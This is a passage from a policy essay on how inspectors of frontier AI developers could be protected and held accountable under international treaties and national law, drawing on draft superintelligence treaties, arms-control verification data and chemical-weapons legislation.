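- Public-records requests can't be used to obtain a company's business secrets from the government, under OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744*, although the inspectorate still receives what the convention entitles it to.

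The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. This power would be a serious problem in an AI agreement, because a government could plausibly say that inspecting any leading model might pose such a threat. Other States would surely claim the same exception.

### Two versions of a superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has two versions of its draft treaty. The version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would place American and Chinese inspectors at any site where a developer planned a training run above a set size. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. They could read code and data under supervision, with their access logged, but could not remove data or storage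 devices.

This protects the developer quite well, but a later clause requires the State to give the treaty's technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Although the inspectors would take nothing away, the organisation that coordinates them would receive the weights. Testing a sealed copy at the developer's site would avoid this.

In the version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article X would let a majority of the Executive Council order a surprise "challenge inspection", and the State would have to grant access within 24 hours. The earlier version appears to require consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could block inspections of its own sites. During the 24 hours, officials could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder to carry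 out a drive in a pocket than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A State would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

Article X also invalidates any non-disclosure agreement that would stop a person from reporting a violation under the treaty. Without this protection, which inspectors can't provide themselves, a developer's employees might risk a lawsuit by talking to inspectors. But the article doesn't cover inspectors' offices, papers or immunity.

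Inspectors would have to take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass to the council only what bears on the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIII* adds a large exception: the agency's Director-General could share detailed information with governments or the public if they decide this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Some exception for public warnings is needed, but this one leaves a great deal to one person's judgment. Since a warning that a model is dangerous seldom needs to include the method for training it, the treaty could let the Director-General issue the warning alone but require a second body's approval to release technical details.

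### A jointly governed secretariat

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Both could keep training AI models, but each would declare training runs above a certain size to the other in advance. National law would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to produce records that reveal tampering. A secretariat governed by both countries would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with lists of chips, and request managed access if something looked wrong.

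This approach combines a treaty with domestic statutes, which seems like the right structure. Daley accepts that the approach depends on both governments wanting the warning. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would gain more by hiding its progress.

Daley's main requirement is "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else the monitoring would reveal. The inspected side should be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on, because Daley does not consider trust in the inspector a sufficient safeguard.

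That conflicts with the consular approach to archives, which bars the host from checking anything. An inspected developer needs to know whether its secrets went into the secretariat's files, and the secretariat needs to keep its suspicions private while it investigates. Reading the inspectors' messages after a delay would meet part of Daley's requirement.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents at home use those doubts to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the two countries never agreed on one. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The limit of 20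 in the draft superintelligence treaty would probably provoke a similar argument.

### Who inspects in 99 arms control mechanisms

At an April 2026 event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the centre's data on 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, reports that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements with more parties, 53% of mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, 26% used a body created by the treaty, and 21% used an outside body.

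Institutions also handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when States are in dispute. This is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and the figures count mechanisms that agreements allow, even those States have used little, such as the chemical convention's challenge inspections.

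Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same data to argue for a new organisation modelled on the chemical inspectorate. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because States rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories and building an international inspectorate over the longer term.

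Andersson Sundén and his co-authors find that the comparison with AI fails in three ways. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, but the chemical convention's procedures have hardly changed since 1997. Inspectors at the atomic and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

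Because of the gap in pay, an AI inspector may well leave to work for a competitor of the developer they inspected. Immunity for official acts should still cover the reports they wrote as an inspector, but it should not cover them if they use an inspected developer's secrets in the new job.

The inspectors in the Uppsala data always worked for a State, a treaty body or an existing international organisation. A private auditor such as METR fits none of these three categories, so the data provide no direct evidence on how private inspectors would fare.

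### Something a developer would lose

Fear of retaliation helps protect consuls, and it would also help protect inspectors if two States inspected each other's AI projects. A private auditor can't retaliate, so something else has to deter interference.

Control over access to chips is one possible source of protection for inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate the chips for the largest training runs. Under this proposal, states without an approved system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing access is powerful, but it works better for getting inspectors admitted than for protecting them afterwards. A developer may already have its chips, and a government might hesitate to cut off a major company for opening one of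 the inspectors' sealed envelopes.

American law could also be an obstacle. The chemical weapons statute in the U.S. Code forbids the government to make a contract or benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right. A chip licence that required a developer to accept searches without a warrant would appear to impose that kind of condition. Congress could leave a similar ban out of an AI law, but developers would probably still challenge the licence condition in court.

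Governments can apply pressure in smaller steps by restricting market access. The European Commission can already order urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Daley suggests that the two governments could suspend each other's market access after a violation.

For smaller violations, a deposit might work better. The developer would pay it before the visit, and a panel could award part of it to the inspectorate if somebody entered the office or read the notes. To deter interference, the deposit has to exceed the developer's gain divided by the chance that the panel finds out. If seeing the findings early were worth $20 million and the panel detected half of all intrusions, the deposit would have to exceed $40 million. At the same odds, a $1 million penalty would deter only a developer that would gain less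 than $500,000.

Publicity is free and already available, since Transluce may report what OpenAI refused. It has less effect on a State project that the public can't see. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes the more general point that voluntary reporting lasts only as long as companies consent to it. Compulsory lists of a data centre's hardware would need a body with the power to demand them, and none exists.

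### Immunity and the courts

Private inspectors have a good case for some immunity. A large developer could sue a small nonprofit over an unwelcome report and ruin it with legal costs, even if the claim failed. Employees would say less to an inspector if a court could force the inspector to name them. Protecting inspectors' notes would also help developers, because a rival in an unrelated lawsuit could otherwise subpoena the notes to look for a developer's methods.

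A private inspector with a diplomat's immunity would answer to almost nobody. If a consul commits a crime, his government can waive his immunity, recall him or pay compensation, and it suffers if it does nothing. A private firm would have no government responsible for it in this way. Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. Auditors are careful partly because they fear such a collapse, and they would fear it less if injured people could never sue.

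The American chemical weapons law lets a company seek compensation without putting the inspector on trial. A company that believes an inspector took or revealed its secrets can sue the United States, which may not plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then makes a plausible case that someone disclosed or took its information without authorisation, the government has to disprove it. The company can also sue a foreign business that received the stolen secrets.

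This arrangement would suit AI inspections well. Dario Amodei has mentioned a figure of $100 million for a trade secret. Damages of that size would bankrupt most nonprofits, so a right to sue METR for the full amount would be worth little to the developer. A government that orders the inspection can afford to pay. Shifting the burden of proof also makes sense, because the developer can't search the inspectors' files to find out what happened.

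The law's sanctions on inspectors are much too harsh. If the United States has to pay, it must sanction the foreign inspector responsible for at least ten years, including blocking the inspector's assets, unless someone compensates the government in full. The law does not limit these sanctions to deliberate leaks. Few engineers would leave a well-paid job to become inspectors if one careless mistake could cost them their savings.

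An AI statute could protect inspectors from personal liability for honest mistakes in their official work and let the government recover its money from the inspectorate's insurer. Ordinary courts would still handle theft, bribery and deliberate leaks. A judge could examine disputed notes in private, so a developer couldn't obtain a whistleblower's name just by accusing an inspector of theft.
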